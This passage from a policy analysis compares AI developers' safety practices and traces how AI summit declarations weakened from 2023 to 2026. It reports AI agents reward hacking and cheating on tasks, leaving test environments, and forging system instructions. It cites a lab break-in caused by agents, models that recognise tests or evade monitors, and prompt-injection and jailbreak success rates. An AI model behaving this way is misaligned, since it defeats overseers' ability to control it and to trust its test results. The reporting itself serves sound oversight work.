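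| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

The five American-owned companies average 1.78 points, compared with 0.74 for the three Chinese ones. The Chinese companies do worst in risk assessment, where the reviewers found almost no material to grade. They do better on current harms, which covers models' scores on safety benchmarks as well as privacy, military use and past incidents. Alibaba and Z.ai score higher than Meta and xAI in that category. So the gap between the countries narrows somewhat when outsiders can test the models. But many of those benchmarks and incidents concern everyday harms, so a good grade does not show that a company is ready for a catastrophe.

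The leading companies also received poor grades. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed, and almost none had an independent review of their safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outside testing finished. During that time, a model could do damage inside the company or escape from it.

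### Does the index penalise silence?

The institute says it cannot easily tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also assumes that companies' official reports are true. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which did not return the survey, have the four lowest scores. Companies with little to report may be less willing to answer, but companies that ignore a survey from an American nonprofit also lose a chance to show what they do. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators.

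A few other indicators favour Western companies or reflect the institute's own views. Companies get credit for reporting to a G7 scheme and for signing the EU's code of practice, though China belongs to neither group. They also get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These indicators are all in the information-sharing area, which makes up one-sixth of the overall score, so they cannot explain most of the gap.

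A more serious objection is that Chinese companies may report to regulators instead of the public. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for this reason. According to the summary, official standards in China often work as requirements in practice, so companies have less need to make their own promises, but no binding national rule sets out how to assess frontier risks. Chinese regulators therefore probably do not hold a full set of mandatory test results on weapons or loss of control that the reviewers missed, though companies may have run such tests privately.

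Mistral has a similar excuse, because it signed the EU code and can deal with the European Commission in private. The institute also collected its evidence two months before the Commission could enforce the duties the EU places on AI companies. But the reviewers also complained that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk in public, which neither point explains.

Transparency about safety is also different from transparency about technology. Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose their training code, dataset sizes or parameter counts. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of at least some models. This helps researchers, because anyone with enough computing power can test those models without asking permission, but they can do so only after release.

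### How much do Chinese companies publish?

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked for published safety results for every model that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 of 857 releases (3.6%), and only nine of those 31 had results published by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis counted results that concerned a named model and covered harmful output, privacy, dangerous abilities or a similar subject, but not general statements that a company had tested its model.

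The 3.6% figure makes Chinese companies look more secretive than they are about their main models. SemiAnalysis counted each version and size separately and did not apply a flagship model's results to smaller versions. The total also includes 116 research models and releases from years when few companies anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies, because companies name and divide their models differently. It also did not publish an equivalent figure for American companies.

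It also found, more importantly for catastrophic risk, that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety reports for some of their major models.

DeepSeek has a public document on how it trains its models that describes safety evaluations, simulated attacks and an internal system for managing risk. The older claim that no leading Chinese company has published a safety policy is therefore now too broad. But DeepSeek's document does not commit the company to stop at any particular level of danger, and in June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published frontier safety framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai.

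Chinese companies have been more open about misbehaving agents. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviews the technical papers these companies published in 2026. Many describe reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing it as intended. Reward hacking was one of the main causes of the break-in at Hugging Face.

DeepSeek disclosed the most. It reported that a model reached the code-sharing site GitHub by another route after losing direct access, tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems during training because more capable agents explore more aggressively, but did not mention that the model tends to look for answers outside its test environment. Frontier Security, an American start-up, found this in August when it tested Kimi K3 in a badly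 configured environment.

Alibaba's AI business compared its Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai in a September paper. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the test environment to look for answers, and Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether the attempts succeeded. Colville found no paper in which a Chinese company admitted that a model had broken through a properly secured environment or attacked an outside system. This may be because it has not happened or because nobody has disclosed it.

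Z.ai has gone furthest in treating the release of weights as a safety decision. In August 2026 it delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, a model it considered comparable to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber defence. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The delay may have given defenders more time, but it could not prevent misuse once the weights were public.

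By October the changes had spread beyond Z.ai. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that month that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot had restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking. American companies took similar steps earlier, so Chinese companies seem to be catching up.

### Pledges and compliance

The AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated an industry pledge in December 2024. China Daily noted that the pledge was voluntary, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai signed it but have not published full frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave companies without frameworks a little credit for signing such pledges, though one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

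Seven of the nine companies in the index signed a separate set of commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks by June 2026, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. The American companies therefore complied better, at least in what they published.

Their compliance has become less meaningful since then. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models came too close to a dangerous threshold. Anthropic replaced a promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending partly on its competitors. OpenAI can adjust its requirements in response to rivals' behaviour, and its leadership can overrule its safety advisory group. Most published thresholds are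 descriptions rather than numbers, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had crossed one.

### Safety testing outside the companies

China has a detailed frontier safety framework, but it comes from a state-backed research institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025. For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, and a red line. A model below both lines can go into ordinary use with monitoring. If a model crosses a yellow line, its developer should strengthen safeguards and control who uses it. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

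The laboratory's first round of tests covered seven risks, including biological weapons, deception and self-replication, and found that no model crossed a red line. Its update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested five: hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers added harder hacking scenarios and studied how agents can go wrong as they expand their own memory. Most of these risks concern loss of control, so Chinese AI researchers clearly study the subject, but DeepSeek and Alibaba do not have to follow the framework.

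Chinese research on frontier AI safety is growing. Concordia AI counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), though comparing two single months may exaggerate or hide the trend. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored about one paper in ten, so the increase is better evidence about Chinese science than about companies' precautions. Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, argued that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

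Concordia AI also runs its own tests. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes its risk-monitoring platform, which covers models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and looks at hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, after launching a new version of the platform, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These results concern the industry as a whole and do not show that Chinese companies are falling behind American ones.

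Companies in China can also submit their models for testing by CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a round in which companies registered for tests in June and July, after which the institute was to issue certificates and publish results. Registration is voluntary, so careless companies can avoid the tests.

### Is the company or the country more important?

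Country accounts for a little over half of the variance in the nine overall scores on the AI Safety Index. Almost all the rest is among the American companies, where Anthropic scores two points higher than xAI, so it would be misleading to describe American companies as careful as a group. The three Chinese companies' scores are much closer together. Nine companies are too few to support a general rule, and France's result depends on Mistral alone.

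Tests of how models behave, which don't depend on what companies disclose, show a similar spread. In December 2026 the American security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, and Anthropic's best models cheated in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Models from China's Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, as were those from the American company Nvidia.

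A company's results also depend on the test. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated often, but two other Google models resisted prompt injection best, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an Nvidia model, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

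Nvidia's results suggest that some of the national gap comes from whether models are open-weight or closed. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and most leading American ones are closed. Nvidia's model is American but open-weight, like those of Z.ai and Moonshot, and open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add filters and fix problems for every user at once.

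In a second test of cheating, which had similar results, DeepSeek did as well as Google's Gemini and slightly better than Grok. In October the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, estimated the chance of cheating at 78% for Grok, 75% for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

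Low cheating rates are only indirect evidence of precautions. OpenAI's agents caused the Hugging Face break-in in July, yet the company had the best results on Gray Swan's test five months later. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem, or its newest models may behave better in tests than elsewhere. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, warned that training can teach models to evade the systems that monitor them.

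An earlier test by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found a larger difference between the countries. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used publicly known tricks to get round the models' safeguards, the DeepSeek models gave harmful answers in 95% to 100% of cases and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*. One of the American models was also open-weight, so openness alone does not explain the gap. But CAISI has a mandate to look for weaknesses in foreign models, and all of these models are now old. The result is better evidence that DeepSeek neglected safeguards in 2025 than that Chinese companies as a group neglect them today.

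### Are companies evidence of their governments' attitudes?

A company may take a precaution because the law requires it, because its leaders want to, or because customers and investors expect it. Only a legal requirement, or pressure from officials, shows much about the government.

All five companies with published frameworks in the AI Safety Index are American-owned. California has required large developers to publish frameworks since January 2026, and the Future of Life Institute links recent updates to approaching deadlines in American states and the EU. But the companies deserve some of the credit, since Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, before any such law. The Trump administration has tried to override the state laws, so it deserves little credit. A publication rule can achieve little on its own. xAI's framework, for example, has thresholds, but reviewers found no procedure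 connecting them to decisions about releasing a model.

The US government has occasionally imposed precautions itself. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, using an export-control directive that cited national security. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. These orders are much better evidence of official concern than the companies' grades are, but they relate to national security and do not show that officials feared loss of control.

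Competition can also stop companies from taking precautions they would otherwise support. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they support being able to slow or pause development, but only if their rivals agree to do the same. A government could solve this problem within its own borders by requiring every company to take the same precautions. The US government has chosen not to, which is evidence about its attitude to catastrophic risk. The companies' weakened pledges mainly show how strong the commercial pressure is.

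Mistral had the lowest grade of the nine companies, even though it operates under EU rules for powerful models that are some of the strictest. We therefore can't judge how much EU officials care about catastrophic risk from Mistral's grade, or how much Mistral cares from the EU's rules.

The link is closer in China, because companies often wait for the government to set standards. The index's reviewers thought that the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflected official rules, and they criticised Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek for leaving long-term safety to the authorities. Official rules can also reduce what the public learns. Colville reports that Z.ai built a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, then removed it from its website and said that future findings would go through state databases. There is a security reason for this, since publishing details of unfixed flaws can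 help attackers, but the change also gives officials more control over what outsiders know.

Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States also has no comprehensive federal rule requiring public disclosure. Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, told the public about it before OpenAI did. Colville thinks a victim in China would be less likely to speak out. If so, a lack of publicly reported incidents is weaker evidence of safety at a Chinese company than at an American one.

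## What happened to safety at the AI summits?

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023. At the first two, in Britain and South Korea, they warned that frontier AI could do severe or even catastrophic harm. The texts from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 contain no such warning. All nine countries that host frontier labs endorsed both the first declaration and the most recent one, so their signatures are weak evidence of how worried they are. The American decision not to back the second *International AI Safety Report* is somewhat better evidence.

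### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak's government wanted the first summit to focus on the dangers of frontier models. It kept the meeting small, with at most 100 people representing 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

The UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) on behalf of 28 countries and the European Union. They saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. They were concerned about both misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

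The governments committed themselves to little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies in response, but each country could classify risks according to its own laws and circumstances. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to explain how they would measure and control dangerous abilities, but set no limit on what a company could build.

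Before the summit, Britain encouraged leading companies to publish their safety policies, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with several companies that governments should help test new models before and after release.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and made safety, innovation and inclusivity its priorities. The leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a short declaration on the first day. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU followed with a longer one, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

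The ministers did not use the word "catastrophic", but they described the dangers much more precisely than the governments at Bletchley had. One "severe risk" was a model that gave meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. Another was a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", for example by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying itself and adapting without permission. The word "propensity" extends this second risk to what a model tends to do, as well as what it could do if someone asked.

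They also agreed to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Britain presented this as the main result of the meeting.

China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but is not among the countries in the Seoul statement. Its absence is poor evidence that its government was unconcerned, because four months later TC260 warned about loss of control in its first framework.

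### What the companies promised in Seoul

The most specific promises came from companies, in a separate text called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen signed at first, including the leading American labs, Mistral, Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu. Each promised to:

- assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before release
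- set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep its models below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a framework covering severe risks before the summit in France.

The fourth promise goes further than anything governments have agreed at a summit, because it could oblige a company to abandon a model. But each company could define its own thresholds, with advice from governments where it saw fit, so it could keep the promise by setting a threshold its models were unlikely to reach. Companies could also withhold details that were commercially sensitive or might increase the risk if published.

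The leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) only "noted" these commitments in their declaration. No government offered to check whether companies kept them, and some companies did not, as the previous section described.

### Paris, February 2025

President Macron wanted the French summit to focus on opportunity. Its main themes, according to CSIS, were innovation, investment, culture, the environment and access to AI for poorer countries. France invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which suited Macron's aim of attracting investment in French AI but made agreement harder.

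The AI Action Summit (2025) statement lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability. One of the six is for AI to be "safe" and "secure", as well as open, inclusive, transparent, ethical and trustworthy. In a short paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul meetings and note the resulting voluntary commitments. The only risk the signatories name is "the risks of AI to information integrity", meaning problems such as false or manipulated information.

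They did not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to propose by then.

The companies had also shifted their attention. Many of those that signed in Seoul had a framework by then, but none presented it at the summit, according to CSIS. Instead, they talked about innovation and showed new products. More than 60 European companies and investors backed a €150 billion initiative for AI in Europe.

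### Vance's speech

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. His four main points, in the transcript published by Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry, that AI must be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs. He added that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies. The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* highlights his best-known line, that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

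Much of Vance's speech was about European law. He objected to the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. None of that concerns catastrophic risk, so it would be wrong to read the whole speech as a dismissal of such risk.

He did mention some dangers. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries gaining AI "capabilities that threaten all of our people". Near the end he compared AI to a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, a French hero of the American Revolution, and said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands and useful in the right ones. The comparison fits misuse well but leaves out loss of control, where the danger does not depend on who has the system.

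Vance said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters". The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. The speech is very strong evidence of the administration's priorities in early 2025, but weaker evidence of its priorities in late 2026, after Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in.

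### Why the United States and Britain refused to sign

About 60 governments and international bodies signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not. Israel is also missing from the list of signatories, although this attracted much less attention.

The United States declined to give its reasons for not signing the statement, Law Gazette reported. According to CSIS, it objected to the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A source close to the organisers told PYMNTS, a business news site, that the refusal was expected because of American resistance to strict regulation. But the statement imposed no regulation, so the reported objections to its wording explain the decision better.

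Britain gave almost the opposite reason for refusing to sign. The government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with harder questions about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, and pointed out that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

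Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was not persuaded by the government's explanation. He told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. A government source gave PYMNTS another explanation, that Britain objected to specific wording it could not get changed.

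A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on global governance or national security, so its official reason for refusing to sign in Paris looks incomplete. Britain and the United States have made the same choice about whether to endorse the declaration at all four summits. This fits the evidence that British ministers wanted to stay in line with President Trump, but does not prove that this was the deciding reason in Paris.

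### Why China signed

In Paris, China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on AI security, PYMNTS reported. China then signed the summit statement, but the United States did not. This made China look like the more cooperative of the two leading hosts of frontier labs.

But China's signature is almost no evidence that it worries about catastrophe, because the statement did not discuss catastrophic risk. China had several other reasons to sign. The signatories favoured open AI models, more help for developing countries and a larger role for the United Nations, all of which China supports. They also listed China's 2025 World AI Conference among the next important meetings on AI.

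### New Delhi, February 2026

India wanted its summit to spread the benefits of AI, especially to countries that had played little part in developing it. It organised the agenda around seven *chakras*, or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency, wider access to AI resources and economic growth. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report from the Indian state broadcaster's News On AIR, describes the result as a broad consensus on using AI for growth and social good.

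Under "Secure and Trusted AI", one of the seven pillars, governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) recognised the importance of security, technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that allow innovation. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, tests and good practices. Using it is voluntary, but it could help a country that has no testing institute.

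The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration, while "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments did not mention the Bletchley and Seoul meetings or the companies' commitments.

Eighty-eight countries and international organisations had endorsed the declaration when it was adopted, and three more joined later. They include the United States, China, Britain, France and all five smaller hosts, as well as Russia and Iran. The text was probably easier for the United States to support because it avoided much of what the country had reportedly disliked in Paris. It promises to respect national sovereignty and does not mention human rights or diversity.

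### The four texts compared

| Summit | Words on the gravest risks | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Governments named both misuse and problems of control |
| Seoul, 2024 | "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | They dropped "catastrophic" but added weapons, deception, self-copying and a plan for thresholds |
| Paris, 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | They dropped severe risks and the thresholds |
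| New Delhi, 2026 | "the potential security aspects" | They dropped the word "risk" and any mention of the earlier summits |

The change is clearest in two similar sentences. At Bletchley, governments wrote that deepening their understanding of the potential risks, and of actions to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The New Delhi sentence does not mention risks, urgency or action. AI became far more capable between the two summits, so a smaller danger cannot explain the change.

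The summit texts lost the most safety content between Seoul and Paris. Seoul was the only summit at which governments described in detail what a dangerous model might do and set themselves a deadline for further work. Bletchley's text used the most alarming word, "catastrophic", but a tester can't check whether a model is catastrophic. Seoul's text is more useful because it describes behavior that a tester can check for, such as a model copying itself.

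### What a signature is worth

The table shows which host countries endorsed each text. For Seoul, it uses the ministers' statement.

| Host country | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
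| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Signatures on summit declarations are a poor measure of a government's concern about AI risk. Britain has signed fewer than the United Arab Emirates, although it spends more on testing frontier models than any other government. France has signed every declaration, but in the same month that it endorsed the one at Bletchley, it was opposing binding rules on frontier models.

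A government risks very little by signing, because none of the four texts is binding. A government that breaks a promise to "deepen understanding" faces no penalty, and the breach would be hard to prove. A signature also does not bind later leaders in practice. The Biden administration endorsed the Bletchley and Seoul texts, but President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI eight months after Seoul.

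The wording of a summit statement is a compromise. A government may sign a weaker text than it wanted because refusing would offend the host, or accept strong wording because it expects nothing to follow. Some signatories in New Delhi may therefore still have been concerned about catastrophic risk, even though the statement doesn't mention it. But none of them cared enough about including a warning to refuse to sign without one.

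Refusing to sign a summit statement is politically riskier than signing, since it attracts criticism and may annoy an ally, but it is just as hard to interpret. The United States and Britain rejected the same statement for nearly opposite reasons, according to their own accounts or to reports.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most lasting product is probably a scientific review. At Bletchley, governments commissioned a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. An interim version was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final version before the meeting in France. The first full edition appeared in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention it.

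The report gives governments a common account of the evidence but does not recommend what they should do. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. The writers have full control of the content, and governments influence it mainly through the experts they nominate to an advisory panel. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

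In the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier, citing the Bletchley declaration, whereas France and India had widened their summits' agendas. They reported that safety testing before release had become harder because models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

According to Bengio's announcement of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated an expert for this edition. The countries include eight of the nine hosts: China, Britain, France, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Bengio confirmed that the ninth, the United States, had declined to back this second edition, though it had backed the first. The first came out in the month Trump took office, so most of the preparation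 happened under Biden.

The decision to withhold support from the report is better evidence of the administration's attitude than its refusal in Paris. Nominating an expert commits a government to nothing, and the report deals with severe risks without the language on diversity or the environment that American officials reportedly disliked. In the same month, the United States endorsed a declaration that did not mention severe risks.

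However, one can infer only so much from this decision. The administration distrusts international bodies in general, and it made the decision before Mythos changed the debate in Washington. CAISI, its own testing centre, was studying several of the same risks. American scientists also took part in the report as writers and advisers, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed drafts. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese AI lab is among the industry reviewers, so a government can support the report without its country's AI companies taking part, or the reverse.

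The report depends heavily on Britain, whose AI Security Institute supplies most of its secretariat. The rest comes from Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. If the British government lost interest, the report could suffer more than it did from the American decision.

### The network of safety institutes

The other lasting product is a network of government institutes that study or test advanced models. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The group included six hosts (the United States, Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea) but not China. The wider group of ministers in Seoul planned for their institutes to share good practice, share test data where appropriate, and work on common testing guidelines.

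The Biden administration launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. According to NIST's launch fact sheet, the network was meant to align countries' work and build a scientific basis for safe AI. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done from their own names.

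Unlike a summit, a network like this lets two institutes test the same model in the same way, so their governments can compare results instead of arguing about methods. Britain and the United States did this with Kimi K3 in July 2026. But the network's members have no collective power over a developer, and China, where Kimi K3 was developed, is not a member.

### Did the summits abandon safety?

Critics think the summits lost their purpose after Seoul. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was vague and unambitious. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS reported that many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley meeting were extremely disappointed, because leaders talked about speeding up AI even as the models and their risks had grown.

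Supporters of the wider agenda reply that the first summit was too narrow. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, University of Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from a focus on AI safety, although they were disappointed with Paris in other respects. AI affects many countries that will never train a frontier model, and their governments have good reason to care about jobs, access and energy. On this view, specialists could continue the safety work through the scientific report and the institutes while leaders discussed everything else.

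The number of signatories is some evidence for the supporters' view. CSIS counts 29 at Bletchley, 11 in Seoul and 61 in Paris. But the Seoul figure covers only the leaders' declaration. The ministers' statement, which has the detailed passages on severe risk, came from 28 governments, including the EU. Measured from that statement, the number of signatories more than doubled between Seoul and Paris, rather than rising more than fivefold.

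The Seoul summit also weakens the argument that governments had to drop severe risks to widen the agenda. Its ministers discussed giving small firms access to computing resources, energy use and education in developing countries, and still wrote several paragraphs on weapons and loss of control. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda accepted that text. A paragraph on severe risks would have fitted easily into the Paris or New Delhi declaration.

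The choice probably had more to do with the hosts' goals. France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, and warnings about catastrophe helped with neither. Still, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called safety and security "critical priorities" in a foreword to the 2026 safety report and drew attention to thresholds for dangerous abilities. His government's declaration later that month included neither point.

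Neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions the safety institutes' network or Bengio's report. The New Delhi declaration does mention an international network of institutions, but that network promotes the use of AI in science. If leaders had meant to delegate safety to the specialists, they could have asked them to report back.

The leaders stopped discussing severe risks in their joint texts, but much of what they had started continued. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and some of these frameworks exist because of the promises made in Seoul. CSIS also found lively discussion of loss of control over AI at the events around the Paris summit.

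Support from 91 signatories matters for sharing AI's benefits, because most potential users live in those countries. For catastrophic risk, support from the two countries that host nearly all the frontier labs would matter more than support from the other 89. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for no more summits and preferred to use existing bodies, such as those at the United Nations.

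### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will hold the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), its two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and progress for everyone, and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". "Safe" is therefore back on the agenda, though safe use is narrower than safe development. Safe use would not obviously cover a model that escapes during a test, before anyone has used it.

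Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, said his country wanted to set up stable and effective processes for international dialogue. That could address one weakness of the summit series, in which each host has been free to drop the previous host's unfinished work. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations with a budget of nearly 6 million Swiss francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

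Switzerland had set its priorities for the 2027 Geneva summit by August 2026. The leaders of Britain and France made their strongest calls for international safeguards after that, so the agenda may still change. The Hindustan Times article *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reported that the United Arab Emirates will work with Switzerland on the Geneva summit and host the next one in 2028.

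## What have the governments agreed outside the summits?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed in November 2026 that humans must take part in major military decisions. None of these agreements limits what either country's labs may build, and by early December the incident channel still had no public rules. In the wider forums of 2026 (the G7, the United Nations and a new organisation in Shanghai), governments committed to even less on catastrophic risk.

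### Geneva and the nuclear understanding

President Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in November 2023. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel. The two governments arranged talks in Geneva for May 2024.

The Americans sent a large delegation and came away disappointed. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon changed the subject to US export controls. The newspaper names only one participant, Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department, so the Chinese account is missing.

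The Chinese delegates may have taken the subject seriously but been unwilling to discuss it with Americans. Four months later, TC260's first framework warned about loss of control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that China naturally saw any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. But he also thought Chinese officials found loss of control abstract, because their plans centred on using AI across the economy rather than on building machines that match people at everything.

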